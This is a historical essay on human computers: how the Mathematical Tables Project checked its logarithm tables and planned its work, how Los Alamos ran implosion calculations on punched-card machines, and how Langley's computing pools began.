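The difference test could still reveal the wrong value of ln 193, because the logarithms of 10035 and 10038 do not depend on it. The nearby fourth differences would be wrong by 10, −35, 40, −10, −10 and 5. The largest error is beside 10036, as it would be if only that entry were wrong. But the rule for a single error, which is to divide the largest by 6, would give about 7 instead of 10, because the half-sized error in ln 10037 also affects that difference. A checker would have to go back to the factors, and similar jumps at other multiples of 193 would help show which factor's logarithm was wrong.

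### Thirteen errors in Wolfram's table

The project compared the first 20 decimal places of all Wolfram's printed logarithms with its own results and found errors in his values for 829, 1099, 1409, 1937, 1938, 2093, 3571, 4757, 6343, 7853, 8023, 8837 and 9623. If the office had used his value of ln 829 without checking it, the error would have entered the logarithms of 119 larger multiples of 829.

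Roegel believes that most or all of the thirteen were misprints. If so, Wolfram's arithmetic was better than his printed table.

According to Archibald, only the errors at 2093 and 8023 were new. Three people had already published the one at 1099, in 1824, 1831 and 1867. Both new errors were in the logarithms of composite numbers (2093 is 7 × 13 × 23, and 8023 is 71 × 113), so any reader could have found them by adding the entries for their factors in the same table.

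Adding the logarithms of a number's factors can show that two entries disagree, but not which one is wrong. In 1824, J. P. Kulik listed an error in Wolfram's logarithm of 1658, but Archibald says Kulik was mistaken. Since 1658 is twice 829, Kulik may have added ln 2 to the wrong value of ln 829 and concluded that the correct entry for 1658 was wrong.

The project's list also omitted errors at 7247 and 8963. Wolfram himself had reported both in a letter of 1781, and F. J. Duarte listed them among the errors in the 1794 reprint. The wrong digits may come after the twentieth decimal place, which the project did not check.

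### From 20 places to 16

The office first applied the difference test to the 20-place logarithms. Near 10,000, the checkers would have needed sixth differences, because the fifth differences of correct logarithms are still about 24 units in the twentieth place. The test could expose a mistake in one addition or a wrong factor, but it could not reliably catch an error of one unit in the last digit, which looks much like ordinary rounding. Roegel expects a few such errors remained.

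An error of one unit in the twentieth place would rarely have affected the printed table. It changes the rounded entry only if the four dropped digits are almost exactly halfway, which happens about once in 10,000 times. Even if one logarithm in ten had such an error, only about one of the 100,000 printed entries would be rounded the wrong way.

After rounding the logarithms to sixteen places, the office took differences again. This could reveal a digit miscopied during rounding, but it would usually miss an entry rounded down instead of up, because that error is at most one unit in the sixteenth place.

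### Sums of ten

For the volumes of decimals, computers went back to the 20-place worksheets and subtracted 4 ln 10 from each logarithm. To check the subtractions, the office added the logarithms in groups of ten. Each group's sum in the first pair of volumes had to exceed the matching sum in the second pair by 40 ln 10, or about 92.103404.

For example, the logarithms of the whole numbers from 50 to 59 add up to 39.968085. Those of 0.0050 to 0.0059 add up to −52.135319, and the difference is 92.103404. If a computer had made a mistake in one of the ten subtractions, this difference would have been wrong.

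The check worked better with the 20-place values than with the printed ones. In Roegel's recomputed third volume, ln 0.0050 is −5.2983173665480367, and the first volume gives ln 50 as 3.9120230054281461. They differ by 9.2103403719761828, but 4 ln 10 rounded to sixteen places is 9.2103403719761827. Rounding each value separately causes this disagreement, so it is not a sign of a mistake.

The sums could not show whether the original logarithms were right. If the worksheet value of ln 53 had been wrong, ln 0.0053 would have been wrong by the same amount, and the totals would still have differed by 40 ln 10. Two opposite errors in the same group could also cancel.

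### Comparison with Thompson

The office then compared its results with the *Logarithmetica Britannica*, a table of common logarithms that Alexander John Thompson was calculating in Britain to 20 decimal places. Thompson published it in parts, and the part for 90,000 to 100,000 appeared in 1924, long before the project existed, according to MDWiki's *Alexander John Thompson*. Because his calculation was separate, agreement with it was much better evidence of accuracy than repeating the additions from Wolfram's values.

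The comparison required multiplying Thompson's logarithms by ln 10 to convert them to natural logarithms. Adding them in groups of ten first meant one long multiplication instead of ten. The comparison covered 80,000 numbers, from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 30,000 to 100,000, so it took about 8,000 multiplications instead of 80,000.

If both sides kept all 20 places, rounding alone could make two totals differ by about 16 units in the twentieth place. An error large enough to matter in the sixteenth place would usually be thousands of those units, so it would stand out. Opposite errors within a group could still cancel, and comparing the sums could not reveal a single entry that was later rounded incorrectly.

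Thompson had not yet published the logarithms from 20,000 to 30,000, but the comparison covered part of that range indirectly. If the office had a wrong value for ln 20123, the same error would have entered ln 40246, which the comparison did include. The same is true of every prime in the gap, and of the smaller primes from Wolfram's table. But if a computer made a mistake adding the logarithms of the factors of a composite number in the gap, the error could be confined to that entry, and only the difference test was likely to find it.

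The comparison found no errors in either table. This is strong evidence that the finished logarithms are accurate, but we can't infer from it how often the relief workers made mistakes, because the office had already corrected the errors found in earlier checks. Roegel gives no count of those corrections.

### The printed volumes

The third volume's layout could mislead readers even when the logarithms were correct. The logarithms of numbers between 0 and 1 are negative, but the volume prints a minus sign only on every fifth entry. When the whole-number part changes between those entries, the table prints the new number without a sign. For instance, it lists ln 0.0004 as 7.82404…, although the true value is −7.82404…. Readers had to take the sign from an earlier entry.

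Readers could also find the logarithms of numbers that fell between the printed entries. To find ln 1.23456, they could take ln 1.2345 from the table, which is 0.210666, and add the logarithm of 1.23456/1.2345, which is about 0.000049. The result is 0.210715. The introduction explained how to get more decimal places.

Wartime shortages forced the printer to use two kinds of paper in the fourth volume. The third volume remained useful enough that the government reissued it as the National Bureau of Standards' *Table of natural logarithms for arguments between zero and five* (1960).

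*Table of Natural Logarithms of All Integers from 1 to 50000* (Ekhad, 2011) reports that an electronic computer reproduced the 501-page first volume in 45 seconds. Shalosh B. Ekhad is the name under which the mathematician Doron Zeilberger credits his machine. The page includes a guess, without giving evidence, that the original took several hundred people less than a year.

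## How much work a few planners could supply

Relief workers could do nearly all the arithmetic in the logarithm table because mathematicians had already chosen the formulas, settled on 20 decimal places and laid out the worksheets. Roegel lists seven technical staff for the first two volumes, headed by Gertrude Blanch, and three more for the other two. The project had about twelve mathematicians at its peak, so most of them worked on this table, though presumably they worked on other tables at the same time.

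### What the planning committee did

Blanch's planning committee began each job by looking for a method. Grier explains that no single journal covered applied mathematics, so useful results could appear in any of a dozen fields, including astronomy, physics and electrical engineering. Blanch therefore sent assistants to search the libraries of Columbia University, New York University and the United Engineering Society.

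The committee could not trust other people's published tables without checking them. In 1941 Blanch published an article on errors in Hayashi's table of Bessel functions for complex numbers, according to MacTutor's *Gertrude Blanch*. Two years later the project published its own table of two of these functions.

Sometimes the planners could not find a good method in the libraries. Blanch had this problem with Mathieu functions, which describe the vibrations of an elliptical drumhead, among other things. These functions repeat regularly only if a constant in their equation has certain values. In a 1946 paper, Blanch wrote that she knew of no published way to improve an approximate value of this constant "except by cumbersome iteration", which meant repeating a calculation until the answer stopped changing. She worked out a method that corrected the constant and the coefficients of the function's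 series.

Once the committee had a method, it chose the number of decimal places and wrote the worksheets. A mistake in a worksheet would affect everyone who used it, so the planners had good reason to work through an example before handing out copies.

The mathematicians also calculated the starting values and scheduled the work. If the multiplication group fell behind, the adders waiting for its products had nothing to do. When the finished sheets came back, a mathematician had to decide whether an odd difference was a mistake or ordinary rounding, and how far back to look for the cause.

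### How much calculation an hour of planning had to produce

With 450 computers and 12 mathematicians, the office had 37.5 computers per mathematician. If everyone worked the same hours and the mathematicians did nothing but plan, each hour of planning had to produce at least 37.5 hours of calculation to keep all the computers busy.

The mathematicians had other duties too. Rankin reports that Rhodes said she and Blanch left their own work until the evening. If all twelve mathematicians spent an eight-hour day supervising and then had three quiet hours to plan, they would have 36 hours to prepare 3,600 hours of calculation. Each hour of planning would have to supply 100 hours of calculation. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Rhodes was speaking only of herself and Blanch.

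Some jobs could meet these targets much more easily than others. The National Bureau of Standards catalogue lists a 1942 table of the sine and cosine integrals from 10 to 100 in steps of 0.01, which is about 18,000 values for the two functions together. The table below compares this job with the logarithms and with an invented physics problem. The times per entry and per step are also invented and include copying and checking.

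| Job | Assumed time | Computer-hours | Planning time allowed at 37.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms of 100,000 numbers | 12 minutes per entry | 20,000 | 533 hours |
| 18,000 sine and cosine integrals | 12 minutes per entry | 3,600 | 96 hours |
| One physics problem with 120 steps | 20 minutes per step | 40 | 1 hour 4 minutes |

One mathematician could spend more than thirteen 40-hour weeks planning the logarithms without leaving the computers short of work. Even if each hour of planning had to supply 100 hours of calculation, the mathematician would still have 200 hours to plan. A longer table needs little extra planning because computers can use the same worksheet for thousands of entries.

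At 12 minutes per entry, the planners would have had less than two and a half weeks to plan the tables of sine and cosine integrals. They probably had more time than that, because these functions are harder to calculate than logarithms and each entry probably took longer.

Nobody could find a method for a new physics problem and write the worksheets in about an hour. If the planners had taken on many such problems, most of the computers would have had nothing to do. A large table could keep the computers busy while the planners prepared something else.

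Solomon Kullback, a leader of the US Army's codebreakers, recalled in an interview quoted by NSA that just after the Second World War they still had a fairly large staff and idle machines. They calculated a table of binomial probabilities, partly because it might be useful in codebreaking and partly, he said, "as a means of keeping people busy".

### Bethe's problem

Blanch is said to have done some special calculations herself, including work for the physicist Hans Bethe, because dividing them among the computers would have taken longer. The evidence for this is indirect. Grier says Bethe used the project to solve problems, but doesn't say who did the arithmetic. A 1941 article in the *Astrophysical Journal* on temperature and density inside the sun lists Blanch, Lowan, Robert Marshak and Bethe as authors. Blanch must have contributed a good deal to be listed, but she could have planned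 the calculation and left the arithmetic to others.

The story is believable because such calculations usually have to be done in sequence. A physicist divides the sun into thin shells, and the pressure in each shell has to support the weight above it. Each shell's calculation needs the results from the one before, so hundreds of extra computers would not make the work faster.

In the invented problem with 120 steps, one mathematician with a desk calculator would need 40 hours. If each step on Blanch's floor passed through three groups and waited 15 minutes for each, it would take 65 minutes instead of 20, and the whole problem would take 130 hours, not counting the time to write the worksheets. Blanch would still save time herself if she could write the worksheets in less than 40 hours, but Bethe would wait more than three times as long for his answer.

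Dividing the work makes more sense if the same calculation has to be repeated with different numbers. For example, a physicist who doesn't know the temperature at the center of the sun might need to try 50 values. That would take 2,000 computer-hours and allow 53 hours of planning. Computers could also work on several versions at once, so one delayed sheet would not leave everyone waiting.

### Secret work and the loss of the relief workers

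Grier writes that by the winter of 1942 the project had become a military research organization. One of its special jobs was to compare ways of bombing the Normandy beaches with a mathematical model by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

Secrecy gave the planners extra work. Someone had to remove the clues from the worksheets before the computers started, then restore the units and interpret the results afterward. Without those clues, even a capable computer could no longer recognize a physically absurd value.

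Officials repeatedly refused to give Blanch a security clearance. According to Grier, they told her she knew too many people of questionable background. MacTutor suggests the reason was her sister's membership in the Communist Party. Neither source explains how she prepared secret calculations without a clearance. The military may have given her the equations without telling her what they were for.

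Archibald (1943) reported in *Queries* that the number of computers had meanwhile fallen to 250 and that the Bureau of Standards and the Navy's Hydrographic Office had taken over 47 members of the project. If the 47 included all twelve mathematicians, at most 35 computers remained, or about three per mathematician. The New York office kept even fewer, since some of the 47 had gone to the Navy.

*NBS-INA*, a history of the Institute for Numerical Analysis by Hestenes and Todd (1991), instead describes the Depression-era staff as about 100 people, mostly unemployed high school mathematicians. Hestenes and Todd wrote partly from memory, more than 30 years after the main events in the book. They also list Cornelius Lanczos among the supervisors, although he did not join until 1943, so they may have combined different periods. NIST's figure of 450 for 1940 is more convincing, especially since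 Archibald still counted 250 after the staff had shrunk.

The smaller office had better equipment, including IBM machines. "We had a much smaller group, but we had equipment," Blanch recalled in a 1973 interview quoted by MacTutor. She also remembered that some of the project's work went to Los Alamos by air because people there needed it.

The change in staff also gave planners a reason to choose different methods. While the WPA was paying hundreds of adders, Blanch gained little by spending a day finding a way to save them a few thousand additions. Once there were three computers for each mathematician, she had much more reason to look for shorter calculations.

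### Lanczos's contribution

Lanczos was good at finding shorter methods, and he ran seminars on computation that helped train the other mathematicians. Einstein recommended him, and NIST's *Cornelius Lanczos* dates his time on the project's staff to 1943 and 1944, so he arrived too late to help with the planning when the project had 450 computers.

ThatsMaths' *Cornelius Lanczos* (2020) says the project extensively used Lanczos's tau method, which approximates the solution of a differential equation with a polynomial. Human computers could then evaluate the polynomial by multiplying and adding.

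For example, the exponential function eˣ satisfies y′ = y, where y′ is the rate at which y changes, and equals 1 when x is 0. No polynomial satisfies this equation exactly. The tau method adds a small error term to the equation and finds a polynomial that satisfies the new equation exactly. For a polynomial with no power higher than x², and for x between 0 and 1, the new equation is:

y′ − y = τ(8x² − 8x + 1)

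The expression in parentheses stays between −1 and 1 over this range, so the polynomial nearly satisfies the original equation everywhere if τ is small. To find τ, let y = 1 + ax + bx². Then y′ = a + 2bx, and matching the terms on each side gives three equations:

a − 1 = τ

2b − a = −8τ

−b = 8τ

The solution is τ = −1/9 and a = b = 8/9, so the polynomial is 1 + 8x/9 + 8x²/9. Its largest error between 0 and 1 is about 0.06. The usual series, cut off after the x² term, is 1 + x + x²/2, which is wrong by about 0.22 when x is 1.

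A real table needed higher powers to get enough decimal places. But if a planner reached the required accuracy with fewer terms, the computers had fewer multiplications and additions for every entry.

### Planners and other limits

The project's list of publications suggests that the relief workers had more time for addition than the mathematicians could put to good use, so adding more computers would not have produced many more tables. Of the 28 main volumes that Grier lists, 16 appeared by the end of 1942, about three a year since work began. Another 12 appeared from 1943 to 1949, just under two a year. The number of volumes per year fell by less than half, although the project lost about four-fifths of its remaining staff in 1943 and also had war work to do. The comparison is imperfect because some of the later volumes probably used calculations that relief workers had already done, and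 the smaller staff had better machines.

From 1938 to 1941, the planners' time was probably the main limit on new tables. Scientists still wanted more functions tabulated. Roegel mentions a 1941 announcement that listed tables the project was still considering as well as those it had finished or begun. Machines were not the main limit either. The relief rules made each calculation slower, but the WPA compensated by supplying more people.

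The project's reputation also made special jobs harder to get. Bethe and a few others brought problems, but many mathematicians ignored Blanch's letters. NIST says Lowan was only moderately successful at finding extra work. Before the war, the project might have received few special jobs even with twice as many planners.

The war brought more special jobs, and the evidence suggests that planning time and security clearances were the main limits on the work during 1942. Blanch had to prepare unfamiliar calculations, hide their purpose and deal with officials who did not trust her, and more workers doing addition could not have helped her with any of this.

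In 1943 money became the main limit, and Lowan had to find paid war work to keep the office open. Archibald warned that many unfinished tables might never be published unless the project kept more of its staff and had calculating machines. The mathematicians now had too few people and machines for the tables they had already planned. After the war, automatic computers began to outperform an office of human computers.

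### What lasted after the office closed

The planners' skills remained useful when electronic machines replaced the human computers. In *Survival Guide* (Wakeman, 2005), Grier said that human computing offices called this work "planning" and that the word "programming" did not replace it until the 1950s. Rhodes herself moved from planning to programming. The IEEE Computer Society describes her as a pioneer programmer, and she stayed at the Bureau until 1964.

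That year the Bureau published the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*. Milton Abramowitz, who had joined the project in 1938, presented an early plan for it at a conference in 1952. Two years later, participants at another conference called for a handbook for the "occasional computer", a term that still referred to a person. Philip Morse, who had supported the project during its relief years, chaired the committee that persuaded the government to pay for the handbook.

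Abramowitz died in July 1958, when twelve chapters were complete. Irene Stegun took over and saw the 1,046-page book through to publication, according to NIST's *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*. She had joined the Bureau in 1943, the year relief funding ended, so she probably learned the work in the smaller wartime office.

Grier probably exaggerates when he says the project trained most of the handbook's authors. Abramowitz, Stegun, Blanch and Lowan wrote seven of the 28 chapters that have named authors. Some of the other 23 authors may also have worked at the project, but several came from universities elsewhere, including two from Cambridge.

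Tables filled more than half of the handbook's pages. The authors and their assistants calculated most of them on desk calculators, although they already expected computer programs to replace such tables. The government sold more than 150,000 copies, and NIST estimates that commercial publishers sold three to six times as many. According to NIST, other authors still cited the book more than 2,000 times a year in the late 1990s. NIST calls it the main reference for the notation and properties of the functions it covers.

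## Running several calculations at once at wartime Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, had to do a much larger step-by-step calculation than the one for Hans Bethe's model of the sun. One of the laboratory's designs relied on implosion, in which ordinary explosives send a shock wave inward to squeeze a core. The physicists had no formula for how the material would move, so they had to start from the conditions at a series of points, calculate the conditions there an instant later, and use those results to calculate the next instant. Every time step repeated the same long list of operations at each point.

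### The hand-computing group

Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, two young physicists from Berkeley, set up a computing pool at Los Alamos in the spring of 1943. It began with about a dozen people, many of them scientists' wives. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) explains that General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, encouraged families to work because they needed no extra housing or security investigation. The pool grew to 25 people, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps.

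Many of the early volunteers had degrees in mathematics or science, unlike most of Gertrude Blanch's computers in New York. Mary Frankel, Stanley's wife, wrote their worksheets and told them how many digits to keep. Five or six computers at a time worked a four-hour shift at desk calculators, often on different parts of the same problem. They ran the more important calculations twice, and a supervisor checked the results as they worked. Most jobs took a few hours to a few days.

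By late 1943 the pool was struggling with calculations for the laboratory's other bomb design, and a housing shortage made it hard to add people. The laboratory ordered IBM punched-card machines like the ones Wallace Eckert had used for astronomy. Before they arrived, implosion became more urgent, and the planners decided to use the machines for implosion calculations instead.

### A trial with index cards

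Frankel, Nelson and Naomi Livesay, a mathematician trained on IBM machines, worked out the sequence of operations in February and March 1944. They had no machines yet, so they tested it with the hand-computing group. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that each person did one operation. One multiplied, another added, and a third only cubed numbers, wrote the results on index cards and passed them on.

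Feynman said the group worked much faster when each person did one operation and passed the card on than when each person did every step, and that it reached the speed predicted for the IBM machines. The gain must have come from people being quicker when they repeated one operation and did not have to stop and work out what came next, because passing the cards along saves no time by itself. Suppose twelve people have to do twelve one-minute operations on each of 50 cards. If each person does one operation, the first card is ready after 12 minutes and another follows every minute, so the whole set takes 61 minutes. If each person instead takes a card and does all twelve operations, the set takes five rounds of 12 minutes, or 60 minutes.

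In April, after the machines arrived, Feynman organized a race between them and the hand group. In *Computing & Computers*, Harlow and Nicholas Metropolis, a physicist who helped run the machines, say the people took an early lead. Lewis says the two sides were nearly tied for two days, until the human computers tired and the machines pulled ahead. The hand calculations also showed whether Frankel, Nelson and Feynman had assembled the machines correctly. IBM could not send anyone to assemble them because the laboratory's location was secret.

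### From machine to machine

Each punched card held the numbers for one point, and a deck of cards described the whole implosion at one instant. According to Harlow and Metropolis, operators took the deck through about a dozen machines to advance the calculation by one time step, and each card spent one to five seconds at each machine. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, lists only eight main machines, so the deck probably went through some of them more than once per time step.

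| Machine | Number at first | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 3 | Multiplied two numbers from a card and punched the result |
| Tabulator | 1 | Added, subtracted and printed |
| Reproducing punch | 1 | Copied decks and punched results |
| Keypunch | 1 | Let an operator type numbers onto cards |
| Sorter | 1 | Sorted cards by one column |
| Collator | 1 | Sorted cards by several columns |

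Even a simple calculation had to pass through several machines. To find the number halfway between a and b, a human computer needed a worksheet with four rows: find a, find b, add them, and divide by 2. In Archer's description of the same job on the machines, the reproducing punch read a and b from two cards and punched both onto a third, along with the digit 5. The sorter put the new card into the deck where the answer was needed. The multiplier then added a and b, treated the 5 as 0.5, multiplied the sum by it, and punched the result. Archer counts eleven operations, and the operators also had to carry the cards between machines.

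The original multipliers could not divide, so an operator had to match the card with another from a deck of reciprocals and then multiply. Someone also had to change the plug boards, the removable panels of wires that controlled what each machine did. Livesay designed the wiring and trained and supervised about 20 operators, who kept the machines running in three shifts, 24 hours a day, six days a week.

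Most of the operators belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, an army unit of soldiers with scientific or technical training. Archer quotes Nelson as saying that none of them had run punched-card machines before. Nelson published his recollections with Metropolis in "Early Computing at Los Alamos" (1982).

When the shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the calculation became too complicated for the machines, so the human computers in the hand group worked out what happened there. The operators then went back to the punched cards.

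### Overlapping the decks

At first the operators took one problem through the machines at a time, so most of the machines were idle while the deck was at one of them. Later they used a different color of card for each problem and started the decks at different times. In this simplified example, three decks go through four stations and spend five minutes at each:

| Minutes | Station 1 | Station 2 | Station 3 | Station 4 |
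|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | White | | | |
| 5–10 | Blue | White | | |
| 10–15 | Yellow | Blue | White | |
| 15–20 | | Yellow | Blue | White |
| 20–25 | | | Yellow | Blue |
| 25–30 | | | | Yellow |

All three decks are finished after 30 minutes. Running them one after another would take 60.

If a job spends t minutes at each of S stations, it takes S·t minutes. Running K jobs one after another takes K·S·t minutes. If the jobs overlap, the first still takes S·t minutes, but another finishes every t minutes after that, so the total is S·t + (K − 1)·t, or (S + K − 1)·t.

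Los Alamos had twelve stations. Assuming a deck spends five minutes at each, three decks take 3 × 12 × 5 = 180 minutes if run one after another and (12 + 3 − 1) × 5 = 70 minutes if they overlap.

| Deck | Finished when run one after another | Finished when overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Blue | 120 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Yellow | 180 minutes | 70 minutes |

Running the other decks alongside it does not finish the white deck any sooner, because the white deck still has to spend five minutes at each of twelve stations. The other decks only use machines that the white deck is not using. The operators also can't start the white deck's next time step early, since that step needs the results of the current one.

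A complete implosion problem needed many time steps. If it needed 100, one deck would take 100 hours. Three problems run one after another would take 300 hours, but overlapping them would cut the total to 100 hours and 10 minutes. The laboratory would get nearly three times as many results in the same time, although it would still wait 100 hours for the first one.

By this arithmetic, the operators could have run twelve decks at once, but Feynman says they ran two or three. One reason is probably that some machines were busier than others. If one of the twelve stations took 15 minutes instead of 5, a single deck would need 70 minutes for a cycle. Four decks would fit, because they would occupy the slow station for only 60 of those minutes. A fifth would bring the total to 75 minutes and slow down all the problems. Los Alamos had only one tabulator and one sorter, and any machine that a deck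 visited twice in a cycle would have reached its limit sooner.

Keeping the decks in order also took effort. Lewis says John von Neumann learned to operate the machines and found the timing of parallel operations so frustrating that he turned against parallel calculation in electronic computers.

### Christy's rush job

Shortly before the first bomb test in July 1945, the physicist Robert Christy asked for a calculation of the design the laboratory would actually use. He wanted the result in about three or four weeks. By Feynman's account, Christy thought this was reasonable because the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, so each one seemed to take two or three weeks. Feynman told him that each problem took much longer, and that the group finished them so often only because it ran several at once.

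Later histories may contain the same misunderstanding. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the first implosion calculation took three months and that Feynman's improvements cut the time to less than three weeks. Lewis gives similar figures and attributes much of the reduction to the colored cards. But the three-week figure probably describes the time between results, because overlapping problems doesn't shorten any one of them. If the group had three problems in progress and finished one every three weeks, each took about nine weeks.

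Feynman then wondered whether the group could finish Christy's problem faster by setting aside all the others. This would make no difference in the simplified arithmetic, but in practice the deck would no longer have to wait for a busy machine, and the operators could give it their full attention. He wrote the challenge on a blackboard, and the operators offered to work double shifts. But a mistake could still use up the time they had gained, because they usually fixed mistakes by going back and repeating the work.

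### Repairing a deck while it was running

New Mexico dust stuck to the electrical contacts in the machines and, according to Harlow and Metropolis, caused at least one error in every third time step. The operators had to correct errors in the more significant digits, but they could ignore errors in the last few because the procedure was designed to keep small errors from growing.

While the group was working on Christy's problem, Feynman was away for three days because his wife had died. When he returned, white, blue and yellow cards were going through the machines, although he had told the operators to run only one problem. They told him to get out and let them finish. The extra cards belonged to the same problem and were part of a new way to correct errors in it.

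The operators had noticed that a mistake spreads slowly, because each point's next values depend only on the current values at that point and the points beside it. If card 39 is wrong, the next time step produces wrong values on cards 38 to 40, and the one after that on cards 37 to 41, but the rest of a 50-card deck is still correct. The operators therefore went back to the mistake and recalculated about ten cards around it, on cards of a different color, while the full deck kept going. The small deck went through the machines faster, so it could catch up. They could then replace the wrong cards with the correct ones.

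Suppose the full deck takes 60 minutes per cycle, half for running the cards and half for carrying them and changing the plug boards. A small deck of ten cards needs only 6 minutes of running time but the same 30 minutes of handling, or 36 minutes in all. If the operators notice the mistake right after the cycle ends, they can use the small deck to redo that cycle and the next two in 108 minutes, while the full deck takes 120 minutes to run its next two cycles. By then, only five cards in the full deck are wrong, and the small deck has the right values for all five.

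If the operators notice the mistake only after three cycles, they have three cycles to redo, and the full deck moves further ahead while they work. The small deck catches up after they have recalculated eight cycles. By then 15 cards are wrong, too many for a ten-card deck to replace. They could use a larger deck, but it would be slower. After 38 cycles, a mistake on card 39 would reach card 1, and no correct cards would be left.

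The method also worked only for mistakes that began in one place. A miswired plug board, or a wrong constant that every card used, would have made the whole deck wrong after one cycle.

The repair decks needed idle machines, just as extra problems did. If the machines had been full of other work, a repair deck would have had to wait while the mistake kept spreading. Clearing out the other problems therefore helped the operators correct mistakes in Christy's problem, even though it did not shorten the normal cycle.

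A repair deck could also contain a mistake. When Feynman walked in, the operators had just found an error in the blue deck and were using a still smaller yellow deck to fix it. They had to correct the blue cards before using them to correct the white ones, and they finished in time for the test.

### Telling the operators what they were calculating

For months the operators had punched and carried cards without knowing what the numbers meant. The army had chosen them for their ability, and according to Archer, their unit had the highest average score in the army on its general classification test. Feynman thought the work was so slow mainly because the operators had been kept uninformed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to explain the project to them.

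Feynman called the result a "complete transformation". The operators worked at night without supervision, improved the procedure and invented some of the programs. He said the group had finished three problems in nine months before the talk and nine in three months after it.

The laboratory's records suggest a smaller improvement. Lewis says the group finished eight implosion problems by the end of 1944, and Archer counts twelve from April to July 1945.

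| Account | Earlier output | Later output | Increase in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Lewis and Archer | 8 problems, April to December 1944 | 12 problems, April to July 1945 | 3.4 times |

Both accounts give the later rate as three problems a month, but they disagree about the earlier rate. Feynman was speaking thirty years afterward, and his low starting figure made the improvement look more dramatic.

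Running three problems at once could account for most of a 3.4-fold increase. Archer calls the colored cards a major part of the improvement and, like Lewis, says the operators introduced them after Feynman's talk. If so, telling the operators the purpose of their work may have raised output mainly by encouraging them to think about the procedure. Feynman mentions the colored cards separately and says "we figured a way" to do it, so it is unclear from his account who had the idea or when.

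Other changes could also have increased output. In November 1944 the group began using new multipliers that could multiply three numbers at once, and some could also divide. The new machines removed several manual operations from every cycle. Harlow and Metropolis attribute the increase to these machines and to working in three shifts. The operators had also gained months of practice.

The group's management changed too. Frankel had become so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising the work. Feynman remembered him making a tabulator calculate and print a table of arctangents, although the laboratory already had one. In January 1945 the laboratory moved Frankel to another group and put Feynman in charge of the calculations, with Metropolis assisting. So in explaining the improvement, Feynman also left out some of the credit due to his own arrival.

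The group finished no problems in March 1945, four months after the multipliers came into use and two months after Frankel left. This is limited evidence that new machines and new management were not enough, because problems took weeks or months, and some of those finished in April were probably well under way in March.

The date of Feynman's talk is also uncertain. His nine months match the period from April 1944 to January 1945, when he replaced Frankel. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave it in April 1945, after the month without results. Archer seems to have chosen that date partly because output rose afterward, so the timing cannot also be evidence that the talk caused the rise.

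Nobody gave the members of the hand group the same explanation. In a recording from the Atomic Heritage Foundation, one person who did calculations for the physicist Robert Serber recalled knowing only that the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly. The group might have provided a useful comparison, but its jobs were too varied to count in the same way as implosion problems, and the histories give no monthly figures for its output.

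In his talk, Feynman told the operators why their work mattered and what the numbers represented, both of which secrecy had kept from Blanch's staff in New York. Knowing why the work mattered could explain their willingness to work at night. Knowing what the numbers represented was more useful for the repair decks, since an operator who knew that neighboring cards represented neighboring points could see why a mistake spread only a little at a time. A planner could have explained how the cards related to the points without mentioning a bomb.

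## Central pools or computers inside engineering groups at Langley

The Langley Memorial Aeronautical Laboratory in Virginia was the main research center of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. Some of its human computers belonged to a central pool that took in work from the whole laboratory. Others were embedded computers, who worked permanently in a wind tunnel or research division. An embedded computer might only have to ask the engineer at the next desk what her numbers represented, whereas at Los Alamos, Feynman needed permission to tell the operators what theirs meant.

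### From wind tunnel to graph

Langley's engineers improved wings and propellers largely by trial and error. According to Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* (2018), an engineer put a scale model in a wind tunnel, studied the measurements, changed one feature slightly and tested again. Somebody had to turn the data from each test into usable numbers before the next one.

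Much of the data came from manometer boards, which were rows of liquid-filled tubes connected to points on the model. The height of the liquid in each tube showed the pressure at one point, and a camera recorded the board during the test. McLennan and Gainer (2012), in *When the Computer Wore a Skirt*, write that most computing jobs consisted of reading the film, doing the calculations and plotting the results.

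In this invented example, a computer has read the film for four equal strips of a wing, from front to back, and written down how far each pressure is above or below that of the undisturbed air, in inches of liquid. She then divides each reading by the dynamic pressure, the rise in pressure where the moving air comes to a stop, which is 10 inches here. The resulting pressure coefficient lets engineers compare tests at different speeds.

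| Strip | Upper surface | Lower surface | Upper coefficient | Lower coefficient | Lower minus upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −8 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −4 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The last column averages 0.80. Multiplying this by the dynamic pressure and the wing's area gives the force at right angles to the wing, which is most of its lift. A real model had many more points, and the engineers repeated the test at a series of angles. The computer could plot both sets of coefficients and measure the area between the curves by tracing its edge with a planimeter.

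Plotting also helped expose mistakes. If the computer misread 8 inches as 18 in the second strip, the average would rise to 1.05, but the wrong point would stick out from the curve, much as a wrong entry does in the difference test. But near the speed of sound, a shock wave can make the pressure on a wing jump. Computers sometimes smoothed their data, and a computer who didn't know the speed of the test could mistake the jump for a misreading and smooth it away.

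### The first pool

Before 1935 Langley's engineers did their own calculations. As the aircraft industry grew, the engineers "were getting pretty busy," the NASA historian Bill Barry says in Physics Today's *What it took to be a NASA computer* (2017). Some people at NACA doubted that a computing pool would be worth the cost of its calculating machines.

Virginia Tucker, a former high school teacher with a mathematics degree, arrived at Langley the day after Labor Day in 1935 and joined four other women in a computing pool in the Administration Building. NASA's *From Computers to Leaders*, a report on a talk by Margot Lee Shetterly, who wrote the book *Hidden Figures*, describes the pool as an experiment. Langley had 75 women computers in 1942, and by 1946 Tucker's department had trained about 400 and placed them in groups across the laboratory.

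Langley's pool was already three years old when the Mathematical Tables Project began, so it cannot have descended from the project, as Grier claims it did. He names no one from Langley among the visitors who copied the New York office's methods, and the two offices did different work. Langley's computers were mostly college graduates with calculating machines, and they processed new experimental data instead of extending tables.

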